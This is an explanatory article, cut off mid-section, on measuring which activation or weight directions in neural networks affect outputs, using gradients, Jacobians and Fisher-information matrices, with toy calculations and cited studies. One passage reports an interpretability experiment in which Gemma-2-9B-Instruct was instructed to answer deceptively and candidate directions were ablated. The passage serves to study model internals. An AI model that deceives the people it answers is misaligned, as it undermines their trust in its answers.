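# Gradient and Fisher-information measures of which directions in a neural network affect its output

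## What does it mean for a direction inside a network to affect its output?

Gradient and Fisher-information measures estimate how much a neural network's output changes when its internal state shifts slightly in a particular direction. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is an *activation*. An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so a researcher can move the point slightly, run the remaining layers from the new position, and compare the new output with the old one. A move in one direction may reverse the network's answer, while an equally long move in another direction leaves it unchanged.

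A *direction* is a vector of length one that specifies which way the point moves. Each number in the activation (a "neuron") has its own direction, along its own axis, but most directions combine many numbers. Researchers study these combinations because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, reports that one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, while models sometimes encode a recognisable concept along one direction. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also form a vector, and a researcher can move that vector along a direction too.

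### A language-model example

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". A language model cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a vector to each. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a running activation at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the work of one layer as a sum:

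new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms each position separately. At any depth, the residual stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Because all layers share the same vector space, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) can treat a direction found at one layer as a direction of the whole stream.

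After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, here the one for "is", and multiplies it by the *unembedding*, a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Those probabilities are the model's output, a distribution over possible next tokens.

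Real activations have thousands of entries, but this invented example uses only three to make it easier to follow. The final activation is (2, 1, 0), and the vocabulary contains only "Paris", "located" and "a", with unembedding rows (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The table shows the output for this activation and for three pushes of equal length, each along one axis.

| Final activation | Logits: Paris, located, a | Probabilities | KL divergence from the original |
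|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), no push | 4, 2, 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0 |
| (2.5, 1, 0) | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.052 |
| (2, 1.5, 0) | 4, 3, 1.5 | 0.690, 0.254, 0.057 | 0.066 |
| (2, 1, 0.5) | 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0 |

The last column needs a word of explanation. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

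The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

The push along the third axis raises every logit by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities don't change. Because this direction affects the logits but not the probability distribution, any claim about sensitivity has to specify which output it concerns.

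### Derivatives, gradients and the Jacobian

Testing every direction by actually pushing along it would take too long in a space with thousands of dimensions. For very small pushes, we can use calculus to estimate the effect instead.

Suppose f(h) is a single number that depends on the activation h. In the miniature, f could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "located", which starts at 2. The *directional derivative* of f along v is the rate at which f changes as h starts to move along v, or in symbols the limit of [f(h + εv) − f(h)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero. The *gradient*, ∇f, collects the derivatives along all the axes into one vector, and the derivative along any other direction follows from it by a dot product:

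rate of change along v = ∇f · v

Among vectors v of length one, this product is largest when v points the same way as the gradient. The gradient is therefore the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the rate of that increase. The rate is zero in every direction at right angles to the gradient.

The gradient of the Paris-minus-located margin is (2, −2, 0). Moving along the second axis lowers the margin by 2 per unit of distance, which matches the table, where a push of 0.5 lowered the margin from 2 to 1. The margin rises fastest, by about 2.83 per unit, when the first entry increases and the second decreases by the same amount.

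Most outputs consist of more than one number, and for these the *Jacobian* replaces the gradient. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a matrix in which each entry is the response of one output component to a change in one input coordinate. Multiplying the Jacobian J by a direction v gives the rates of change of all the outputs at once. In the miniature, the Jacobian of the logits is the unembedding matrix, because that step is linear. For an earlier layer, the Jacobian includes the effect of all the later layers and differs from one input to the next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that a small perturbation at one layer and one token position shifts the final-layer activation at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian describes this shift to first order, and the unembedding converts it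 into changes in the logits.

A gradient gives the first-order approximation f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + ∇f · δ, which is reliable when the displacement δ is small but can fail badly when it isn't. When the output is a whole distribution, the Fisher information matrix gives the leading term of the KL divergence that a small displacement causes.

These tools are older than language models. Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter, comes from R. A. Fisher's work on statistical estimation in the 1920s. *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2008) traces the history of that work. In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, Amari (1998) applied the geometry of statistical models to neural network training, using a "natural" gradient that points in the steepest direction in cases where the ordinary gradient does not. In *Deep Inside Convolutional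 Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made saliency maps by differentiating an image classifier's score for a class with respect to every pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network. They credited an earlier, similar technique.

### Variance, decodability, sensitivity and functional influence

When someone calls a direction "important", they may have any of four properties in mind.

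*Variance* is how widely activations spread along the direction from one input to the next. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, ranks directions by it. Variance depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them. If the third entry in the miniature ranged from −100 to 100 across prompts, it would dominate such an analysis without changing any probability. Tanvir and Zhong (2026) point out more generally in *FISHER-IRG* that large variance may reflect frequent nuisance variation, while a direction with small variance may strongly influence the prediction.

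*Decodability* is whether an observer can recover information from the activations along the direction. Researchers usually test this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues with showing that probes can score well on properties a model doesn't need for its task, and Elazar and colleagues with removing decodable information to test whether the model uses it.

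Gradients and Fisher information measure *sensitivity*, which is how much the output changes per unit of a small change to the activation along the direction. Sensitivity depends on the activation where it is measured, so the same direction can have high sensitivity for one prompt and near zero for another. A single score for a direction is usually an average over many prompts.

A direction's *functional influence* is the part it plays in producing the model's behaviour on the inputs the model receives. Most people who want to explain a model are looking for this property. Barez and colleagues include something close to it in their definition of a "feature", which must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it.

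A car trip shows how something can have some of these properties without others. The speedometer needle has variance and decodability without sensitivity. It swings across its dial and anyone can read the speed from it, but bending it with a finger would not slow the car. The steering wheel has sensitivity with little variance on a straight motorway, where it hardly moves but a slight turn sends the car into the next lane. The handbrake has sensitivity without functional influence. Even a light pull would slow the car, but the driver never uses it on this journey, which would go the same way if the cable had snapped. The brake pedal has functional influence without sensitivity to very small pushes. The driver depends on it at every junction, but its first few millimetres of travel do nothing, so testing it with a small enough push would make it seem useless.

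### Testing a direction by intervention

A derivative cannot establish functional influence, so researchers test for it with *finite interventions*, which change the activation by a definite amount and then run the rest of the network as usual. Three kinds recur in this literature.

*Ablation* removes a direction. The simplest form subtracts the activation's component along v, replacing h with h − (h · v)v. Another version sets that component to its average over many inputs. If the behaviour persists, it did not depend on what was removed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to compare probes and gradients on the same set of directions. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to label True or False. The candidates were 16,384 directions at one layer from a sparse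 autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the candidates by alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by the gradient of the True-minus-False logit margin. Only 12 candidates appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

They then removed 16 candidates at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing the candidates with the largest gradients flipped 5.4% of answers, removing those closest to the probe flipped 6.1%, and removing a random set flipped 0.8%. Removing candidates that ranked high on both measures flipped 12.1% and shifted the model's next-token distribution by 0.11 nats on average, roughly twice the larger shifts in the small example above.

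The candidates ranked highest by gradient mattered nearly seven times as often as random ones, but the gradient was a poor guide to the largest effects. This may be partly because removing a direction v changes f by about −(h · v)(∇f · v), by the straight-line approximation, and a ranking by gradient uses only the second factor. If the activation barely extends along v, there is almost nothing to remove, however sensitive the output would be to a push. Tiwari and colleagues list this among their possible explanations, along with high-gradient candidates that have the wrong sign or lie outside the region where the model's activations fall. Their evidence comes mainly from one model, one layer and one task.

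*Activation patching* replaces all or part of an activation with its value from another input. If the network then gives the other input's answer, the replaced part carried information that determines which of the two answers the network gives. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied patching and probing to vision transformers that count objects in images, and the two methods disagreed. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction even though probes could recover little information about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction.

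In *steering*, a researcher adds a chosen amount of a direction to the activation while the model generates text, and checks whether the text changes. A change is evidence that the direction can control a behaviour, but it does not show that the model ordinarily uses that direction. Other directions may also matter. For example, according to Barez and colleagues, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not capture everything the model encodes about refusal. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) accordingly treats decoding future story events and the effect of steering on those events as separate findings.

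Interventions also have faults. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two in interventions that use probes to remove or alter a property. The removal can be incomplete, so that the model still recovers the information from what remains, or it can damage other properties that correlate with the target. Incomplete removal makes a direction look less important than it is, and damage to other properties makes it look more important.

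## How do gradients and Fisher information measure sensitivity along an activation direction?

Gradients, Jacobians and the Fisher information matrix each measure sensitivity for a different kind of output, and they can rank the same directions differently.

An invented model, smaller than the earlier one, lets a reader check all of them by hand. Its final activation has two entries, and its vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with these unembedding rows:

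w_A = (1, 0), w_B = (−1, 0), w_C = (0, 0.2)

At the activation (0, 0), every logit is zero, so each token has probability 1/3. Moving along the first axis makes A more likely than B, and moving along the second makes C slightly more likely than A or B.

### The gradient of a single number

Researchers usually differentiate a logit, a difference between two logits, or the loss. For a language model the loss is −log p(y), where y is the token that actually came next in the text. A logit is linear in the final activation, so its gradient is simply the token's unembedding row, and the gradient of a logit difference is the difference between two rows. The loss takes one more step, because a token's probability depends on all the logits. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes log p(y) as the token's logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and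 differentiates:

∇ log p(y) = w_y − w̄, where w̄ = Σ_y p(y) w_y

Here w̄ is the average unembedding row, weighted by the model's current probabilities. In the small model it is (0, 0.067).

| Scalar | Gradient at (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| Logit of A | (1, 0) |
| Logit of C | (0, 0.2) |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | (2, 0) |
| Logit of A minus logit of C | (1, −0.2) |
| Loss when A comes next | (−1, 0.067) |
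| Loss when C comes next | (0, −0.133) |

The sensitivity of a scalar f along a direction v is the size of ∇f · v. In the last row of the table, where C comes next, the gradient of the loss has no component along the first axis, so a researcher who scored directions by this loss would give that axis a zero. Yet a push along the first axis shifts probability between A and B faster than a push in any other direction changes any of the probabilities. The loss depends only on the probability of C, which stays the same to first order because A gains exactly what B loses. The loss on one label can therefore miss directions that strongly affect the output distribution.

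The same thing happens in real models. In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, 4,095 independent directions are orthogonal to any one gradient and therefore score zero. Taking the gradient of a different scalar would give a different set of directions a score of zero.

The advantage of the gradient is that it takes little compute. For the activation h at an earlier layer, the chain rule gives ∇_h f = Jᵀ ∇f, where J is the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to h, and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the final activation. Backpropagation computes this product for all the entries of h in a single backward pass.

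### The singular vectors of the Jacobian

A researcher who doesn't want to single out one number can keep the whole list of outputs. If J is now the Jacobian of that list, the squared rate of change along v is

‖Jv‖² = vᵀ Jᵀ J v

The *singular value decomposition* gives the directions for which this is largest. It expresses J as a sum of terms σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, where the vᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in activation space, the uᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in output space, and the σᵢ are non-negative numbers called singular values, listed in descending order. Moving the activation one unit along vᵢ moves the output by σᵢ along uᵢ. So v₁ is the most sensitive direction, v₂ is the most sensitive direction perpendicular to v₁, and so on.

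For the logits of the small model, J is the unembedding matrix. Its singular values are 1.41 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second, so the squared sensitivities differ by a factor of 50.

But adding (0, 5) to every unembedding row raises every logit by the same amount, five times the second entry of the activation, so the output probabilities stay the same at every activation. Yet the singular value along the second axis rises from 0.2 to 8.8, and the second axis replaces the first as the "most sensitive" direction. Even without such a shift, the length of a change in logits counts a token with a probability of one in a million as heavily as the most likely token. A measure of the effect on the distribution has to weight tokens by their probability.

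### The Fisher matrix and the KL divergence

Write g_y for the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the activation. There is one such vector for every token in the vocabulary, whether or not it appeared in the text. The Fisher information matrix combines them:

F = Σ_y p(y) g_y g_yᵀ

The product g gᵀ is a square matrix, and multiplying it by v on both sides gives (g · v)². So for any direction v,

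vᵀ F v = Σ_y p(y) (g_y · v)²

This is the squared rate at which a token's log-probability changes along v, averaged over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, so more probable tokens count for more. The formula doesn't use observed labels.

The trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals Σ_y p(y) ‖g_y‖², the expected squared length of the gradient. In the small model the three squared lengths are 1.004, 1.004 and 0.018, and their average is 0.676. The trace is also the sum of the sensitivities along any full set of perpendicular directions, so it gives the total sensitivity but does not show how unevenly it is spread across those directions.

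Why average the squares and not the gradients themselves? Because the gradients always average to zero. Probabilities sum to one wherever the activation is, so

Σ_y p(y) g_y = Σ_y ∇p(y) = ∇(1) = 0

The same fact explains the link between F and the KL divergence. Let δ be a small displacement of the activation. The divergence between the old and the new distribution is

KL(p_h ‖ p_{h+δ}) = Σ_y p(y | h) [log p(y | h) − log p(y | h + δ)]

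Expanding the last term to second order in δ gives two pieces:

KL ≈ −(Σ_y p(y) g_y) · δ − ½ δᵀ (Σ_y p(y) ∇² log p(y)) δ

The first piece is zero, as just shown. For the second, differentiating a logarithm twice gives ∇² log p = ∇²p / p − g gᵀ. After weighting by p and summing over tokens, the ∇²p terms add up to the second derivative of 1, which is again zero, and only −F remains. Therefore

KL(p_h ‖ p_{h+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

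A push of length ε along v costs about ½ ε² vᵀFv nats. Doubling the push quadruples the cost.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, expand the divergence with its two distributions swapped and get the same leading term, so their order doesn't matter for small pushes. The expansion requires every token probability to be above zero. Softmax guarantees this in exact arithmetic, though some probabilities come very close to zero. Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, states the condition explicitly and, near the boundary, considers only activations where every probability exceeds a fixed floor.

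### The output Fisher matrix

At the final activation each gradient g_y is w_y − w̄, and the Fisher matrix takes a form that statisticians know well:

H = Σ_y p(y) (w_y − w̄)(w_y − w̄)ᵀ

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes H as the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows under the current prediction. The score vᵀHv is the variance of w_y · v, the rate at which token y's logit changes along a direction v. If all the logits change at the same rate, the prediction doesn't change and the variance is zero. Adding (0, 5) to every row shifts all these rates by the same amount, so H stays the same.

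In the small model the first entries of the rows are 1, −1 and 0, with mean 0 and variance 0.667. The second entries are 0, 0 and 0.2, with mean 0.067 and variance 0.0089. The two don't covary, so

H = diag(0.667, 0.0089)

A step of 0.1 along the first axis produces a KL divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 0.667, or about 0.0033 nats. The same step along the second axis produces about 0.000044 nats, 75 times less. A step along the second axis would have to be about 8.7 times as long to produce the same divergence as the first.

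We can check these numbers exactly, because Wang and colleagues show that the divergence equals A(h + δ) − A(h) − w̄ · δ, where A(h) = log Σ_y exp(w_y · h) is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. For the step along the first axis, this formula gives 0.003331 nats and the quadratic approximation gives 0.003333. The two values are this close because this is a tiny step in a toy model.

H depends on the token probabilities as well as the unembedding matrix, so it changes from prompt to prompt and differs greatly between confident and uncertain predictions. Mabrok writes H as Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W is the unembedding matrix and p is the vector of token probabilities, and notes that its rank can't exceed the activation's dimension or the vocabulary size minus one, whichever is smaller. In a large language model, the vocabulary is much larger than the activation's dimension, so this bound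 doesn't force the sensitivity to be zero in any direction. The probabilities do more to limit the number of sensitive directions, because a token with negligible probability usually adds almost nothing to H.

### Carrying the matrix back to an earlier layer

Researchers mostly want to study directions in the middle of a network, and there the later layers stand between the push and the output. To first order a displacement δ at layer ℓ arrives at the final activation as Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of everything in between. Putting Jδ into the formula for H gives

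KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀ H (Jδ) = ½ δᵀ G δ, with G = Jᵀ H J

G is the central object of this literature, and Wang and colleagues call it the pullback Fisher metric. The gradient of log p(y) at layer ℓ is Jᵀ(w_y − w̄), and G equals the Fisher matrix F built from these gradients, so it isn't a new quantity. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the corresponding factorisation for a network's weights and credits it to Park and colleagues in 2000.

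Writing the matrix as JᵀHJ separates two reasons a direction can score high. The later layers may amplify a change along it, or the change may reach the output along a direction that separates likely tokens. The matrix can also be computed one layer at a time. If A is the Jacobian of a single layer and G is the matrix after that layer, the matrix before it is AᵀGA.

Layer normalisation rescales an activation to a standard mean and spread, so its output doesn't change when all the entries shift by the same amount or when the activation is stretched away from its mean. But in common transformer designs, the normalisation sits on a side branch that feeds the attention or the MLP, while the residual stream carries the original vector forward unchanged. Wang and colleagues use this to show that a push along either of these directions survives the layer, so repeated normalisation alone doesn't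 cause directions with exactly zero sensitivity to build up from layer to layer.

The Fisher matrix G depends on how the activation is changed, so a careful report of a sensitivity score specifies the intervention. Tanvir and Zhong change the activation at one token position and hold the others fixed. They point out that an activation averaged over positions has no Fisher matrix until someone decides how to distribute a change in the average across the individual tokens.

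Sensitivity also depends, less obviously, on the units of the activations. Suppose an earlier layer of the small model passes its two entries on unchanged. Then J is the identity and G equals H, with the first axis 75 times as sensitive as the second. Now rebuild the model so that this layer stores the second entry at one-twentieth of its size and the next layer multiplies it by 20. The model behaves exactly as before, but the new Jacobian is diag(1, 20) and G becomes diag(0.667, 3.56), so the second axis is now the more sensitive one per unit of length. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes the general point that the same input–output function can run in any set of activation coordinates related by an invertible linear map. The predicted effect on the output, ½ δᵀGδ, of the same underlying change is equal in all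 of them, but the ranking of unit directions can differ. Activations along the second axis of the rebuilt layer are also twenty times smaller, so a push of length one, which was ordinary before, is now very large relative to them. A comparison of sensitivities across directions should therefore also consider how far activations normally extend along each.

### Why G is also a curvature matrix

The same matrix turns up in optimisation under another name. At the final activation, which I'll write here as z to keep it apart from h, the loss for label y is A(z) − w_y · z. Its second derivative is H whatever the label, because the label enters only through a term that is linear in z. Carried back to h, the loss has the second derivative

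∇²L = Jᵀ H J + Σ_k (∂L/∂z_k) ∇²z_k

The first term comes from the curvature of the softmax, and the second from the curvature of the network's own layers. Dropping the second term leaves the *generalized Gauss-Newton matrix*, which therefore equals G. Martens proves this equality for any output distribution in an exponential family whose natural parameters are the network's outputs, such as a softmax over logits. Treating the softmax as part of the network instead of the loss gives a Gauss-Newton matrix that is somewhat further from the true second derivative.

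The dropped term can have either sign, so the full second derivative can be negative along some directions, whereas vᵀGv is an average of squares and cannot be. The dropped term averages to zero over labels drawn from the model's own distribution, for the same reason that the gradients g_y do. G therefore equals the expected second derivative of the loss when the model supplies the labels, but only approximates it when the labels come from text. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the error of that approximation and shows that it shrinks as the model fits the data better, vanishing when the fit is perfect. Because G is a Gauss-Newton matrix, anyone measuring sensitivity can apply decades of methods for handling such matrices without modification.

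### Estimating the matrix in a large model

Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has activations of 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. Building J column by column would take 4,096 Jacobian-vector products for each activation. Most uses of G need only its product with a few vectors, and Martens describes how to compute such a product without forming G. The product Gv = Jᵀ(H(Jv)) is computed from right to left. A forward pass of v through the linearised network gives Jv, multiplying by the output Fisher matrix H gives H(Jv), and an ordinary backward pass applies Jᵀ.

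Wang and colleagues adapted this method to 8-billion-parameter models. For the forward part, they ran the remaining layers twice, from h + εv and from h − εv with ε = 0.0001, and divided the difference between the results by 2ε. Automatic differentiation could compute this part in one pass, but it conflicted with the optimised attention and normalisation code that models of this size rely on. The backward part is exact and takes one partial backward pass, so each product Gv needs two partial forward passes and one partial backward pass. Scoring a single direction takes less computation because vᵀGv = (Jv)ᵀH(Jv) needs no backward pass.

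Multiplying by H would involve every token in the vocabulary, so researchers keep only the most probable tokens. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and recomputed the average row over those tokens. This reduces the computation to K × d operations for K tokens and d activation entries. They report that the resulting spectrum stayed stable when they varied K. Tanvir and Zhong also truncate, but they take each gradient from the full distribution and rescale only the weights. Their result approximates the full Fisher matrix but isn't the exact Fisher matrix of any smaller vocabulary.

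Truncation is safe only if the discarded tokens have low probability and rows close to the average. A token's contribution to H is its probability times the squared distance of its row from the average, so a token with probability 0.001 whose row lies 30 units away still adds 0.9 to the total. Tanvir and Zhong therefore recommend checking how the results depend on the cutoff, as well as how much probability it retains. They store the gradients, each scaled by the square root of its token's weight, as the columns of a tall matrix B, so that F is BBᵀ and its product with v is B(Bᵀv). This requires computing a gradient for every retained token, but each later product then takes very little computation.

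Wang and colleagues found the leading directions with a *randomized low-rank decomposition*. They multiplied G by 70 random vectors. Each product is a blend of G's eigenvectors, with the most sensitive ones weighted most heavily, so the subspace spanned by the 70 products almost certainly contains close approximations to the leading eigenvectors. They then computed the action of G within that subspace, a 70 × 70 matrix, diagonalized it, and kept the top 50 directions. This takes 140 products with G, which at the rate above means 280 partial forward passes and 140 backward ones, compared with thousands of passes for the full Jacobian. The runs on GPT-2 Small, where they computed the exact matrix, took 31.4 GPU-hours for 600 cases, while the runs on the far larger Llama-3-8B, where they used the randomized method, took 10.8 GPU-hours for 450.

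The method returns only the top 50 directions of the spectrum, so it can't distinguish a direction of low sensitivity outside that set from one of no sensitivity. The argument that 50 directions are enough is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues justify the number because the effective rank they measured was far smaller, but on the 8B models they measured it inside the 50-dimensional subspace, where it could not exceed 50. The measurement does give the argument some support, since a flat spectrum would have produced a value near 50 and they found values in the single digits. However, the measurement would miss a long tail of weak directions that together carried a good deal of sensitivity.

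The trace of the Fisher matrix gives the total sensitivity over all directions. Liu and colleagues used it to estimate quickly how easily added context changes a model's answer to a factual question. An earlier measure, the mutual information between contexts and answers, required hundreds of forward passes per question, each with a different context. Liu and colleagues instead computed the trace of the Fisher matrix over the question's input embeddings. The full matrix would have had about 10¹² entries, but its trace requires only the gradients of the most probable tokens. Their method ran 70 times faster than estimating the mutual information from 256 contexts.

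Across 14 models, the rank correlation between the trace and the sampling estimate it replaced was between 0.56 and 0.77 over all questions, but only between 0.18 and 0.47 over yes-or-no questions. Using the trace amounts to assuming that a context is equally likely to push the embeddings in any direction, an assumption that Liu and colleagues themselves say lacks theoretical motivation. Real contexts surely favour some directions over others, and their displacements may not be small, so a moderate correlation is roughly what we should expect.

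We can also avoid summing over tokens by drawing one token y from the model's predicted distribution, computing the gradient g_y with one backward pass, and using g_y g_yᵀ as the estimate. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) describes this method and notes that it keeps the estimate unbiased. *Continual learning* studies how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones, and its methods often need the Fisher matrix of the weights. In the small model, drawing A or B gives a squared sensitivity of 1 along the first axis, and drawing C gives 0. The average over many draws is the correct value, 0.667, but any single draw gives a poor estimate.

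### The empirical Fisher and its faults

A very similar calculation uses the token that really came next in the text in place of a token drawn from the model. The result is the *empirical Fisher*:

F̃ = average over the data of g_y g_yᵀ, with y the observed label

The empirical Fisher is popular because training already computes the gradient of the loss on observed labels, and squaring it takes almost no extra computation. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial on a widely used approximation to curvature matrices, includes the empirical Fisher for its computational advantages but stresses that it differs from both the Fisher and the Gauss-Newton matrix.

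Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample estimate of the Fisher matrix, because it uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predicted distribution. The difference is easy to see in the small model.

| Matrix at (0, 0) | Squared sensitivity, first axis | Squared sensitivity, second axis |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | 0.667 | 0.0089 |
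| Empirical Fisher, A comes next | 1 | 0.0044 |
| Empirical Fisher, C comes next | 0 | 0.0178 |

If C is the observed token, the empirical Fisher assigns a score of zero to the most sensitive direction and all the sensitivity to the other axis. Processing the same text a thousand times gives the same result because the label is always C. Averaging over a thousand labels sampled from the model would give scores close to the true values.

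A mismatch between the model and the data also distorts the overall scale of the empirical Fisher matrix. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and gives one of them a probability of 0.99. If D is the distance between their unembedding rows, the true squared sensitivity along the line joining the rows is 0.99 × 0.01 × D², or 0.0099 D². The empirical version is 0.0001 D² if the likely token comes next and 0.98 D² if the unlikely one does. The first is 99 times too small and the second 99 times too large, although the model and its activation are the same in both cases. The empirical Fisher depends on the probability the model gave the label as well as on the sensitivity of the output. Martens gives a simpler example with one parameter θ and the loss ½θ². The true Fisher is 1 everywhere, while the empirical version is θ², which is zero at the minimum.

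Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher if the model can match the true distribution of labels and there is enough data, relative to the model's capacity, for it to do so. They were responding to defenders of the empirical Fisher, who had argued that it approaches the true one when the model fits the data well. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy, but a bad one for misspecified models with at least 85% accuracy. The approximation can also fail for very flexible networks, because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. Each example's gradient then shrinks towards zero, and so does the empirical Fisher, but the true curvature generally doesn't.

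A second defence is that the empirical Fisher satisfies the formal definition of a generalized Gauss-Newton matrix if one treats the probability of the observed label as the network's output and −log as the loss. Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but argue that the result is not useful. The term that a Gauss-Newton matrix drops is supposed to become negligible when the fit is good, but with this choice of output and loss it never can, because the slope of the logarithm is never zero for a probability.

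Most of their experiments use these matrices to guide training on small regression and classification problems, where the empirical Fisher sometimes worked and sometimes sent the update in nearly the opposite direction to the true Fisher. Those experiments don't test how often the empirical Fisher misranks activation directions in a large language model. But the algebra is the same for activations as for weights, so their advice still applies. Sampling one token from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher and takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher, so saving computation is a weak reason to use the empirical one. They acknowledge that methods built on the empirical Fisher have worked in practice, and suggest that it may help training by measuring noise in the gradients rather than curvature.

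The rank of an estimated Fisher matrix also limits how many sensitive directions it can show. Martens notes that the empirical Fisher of n examples has rank at most n, whereas the rank of the true Fisher can reach n times that of the output Fisher matrix. On a single prompt with a single label, the empirical Fisher has one sensitive direction (or none, if the gradient is zero), however many the model has. Sampled labels have the same limitation until many are drawn. A finding that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions is therefore weak evidence unless the estimate could have shown more.

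Papers use these names inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. As Kunstner and colleagues explain, authors close to statistics use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix with real inputs and outcomes drawn from the model, which machine-learning authors simply call the Fisher. Some machine-learning papers also shorten "empirical Fisher" to "Fisher" when they mean the version with observed labels.

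### Averaging over prompts, before or after squaring

G describes one activation on one prompt, so a general score for a direction has to average over many prompts. We can either average the Jacobians and then compute a sensitivity, or compute a squared sensitivity for each prompt and average those. These two methods can give very different answers.

Averaging Jacobians over prompts before computing sensitivity can hide the most sensitive direction. Suppose an earlier layer of the small model leads to the same final activation, (0, 0), on two prompts. On the first prompt, the layers in between pass a push along the first axis through unchanged. On the second, they reverse its sign, as a network might if the sentence contained "not". The Jacobians are diag(1, 1) and diag(−1, 1), and their average is diag(0, 1). Carrying H back through the average Jacobian gives diag(0, 0.0089), so the first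 axis appears to have no effect. Carrying H back through each Jacobian separately gives diag(0.667, 0.0089) on both prompts, so the average of the two results still shows that the first axis is the most sensitive direction.

The general relation is a familiar one from statistics:

average of x² = (average of x)² + variance of x

Kunstner and colleagues decompose the average outer product of the gradients into the outer product of the average gradient plus the covariance of the individual gradients. Averaging the gradients before taking the outer product keeps only the first term. A low score after averaging can therefore mean that the direction has little effect on the output, or that it has a large effect whose sign varies from prompt to prompt.

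Squared sensitivities can't cancel across prompts, because each prompt's contribution is zero or positive. Martens notes that, for the same reason, a subset of the data gives a more reliable estimate of the Gauss-Newton matrix than of the full second derivative, whose contributions have mixed signs. The size of an average is much harder to estimate when positive and negative values nearly cancel.

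The average of the squared scores also measures a push's average effect over a set of inputs. Tanvir and Zhong show that if F̄ is the average of the Fisher matrices over those inputs, applying the same push tv to each one produces an average KL divergence of ½ t² vᵀF̄v, to leading order. Picozzi averages the matrix over a set of reference prompts and uses the result to design changes that affect the model's behaviour on those prompts as little as possible. The changes carried over to prompts outside the set, and they altered behaviour on the reference prompts less than changes designed with ordinary distance did.

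The average signed derivative is the right measure for choosing one fixed vector to add to every activation, for example to raise the probability of polite replies. The vector's effect needs to have the same sign nearly everywhere. The average of squared derivatives ignores sign, so it can be large for a direction that makes half the replies ruder.

The average of squares can also mislead, because it hides differences between prompts. A direction that scores 100 on one prompt and 0 on the other 99 gets the same average as a direction that scores 1 on all of them. The averaged matrix gives a direction a score of zero only if every prompt does. So if each prompt has only a few sensitive directions but they differ from prompt to prompt, the average spreads the sensitivity over many directions and doesn't show how concentrated it was on each prompt.

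## How is sensitivity measured along weight directions?

The weights of a network form one long vector θ, and the formulas for activations carry over to it with little change. Moving the weights by a small δ shifts the prediction on a prompt x by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ nats, where

F(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) g_y g_yᵀ

and g_y is now the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to θ. The main difference is how far a push reaches. Changing an activation affects one prompt, from one token position onwards, whereas a weight takes part in processing every position of every prompt. Scores for weight directions are therefore usually averages of F(x) over many prompts.

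### The size of the matrix

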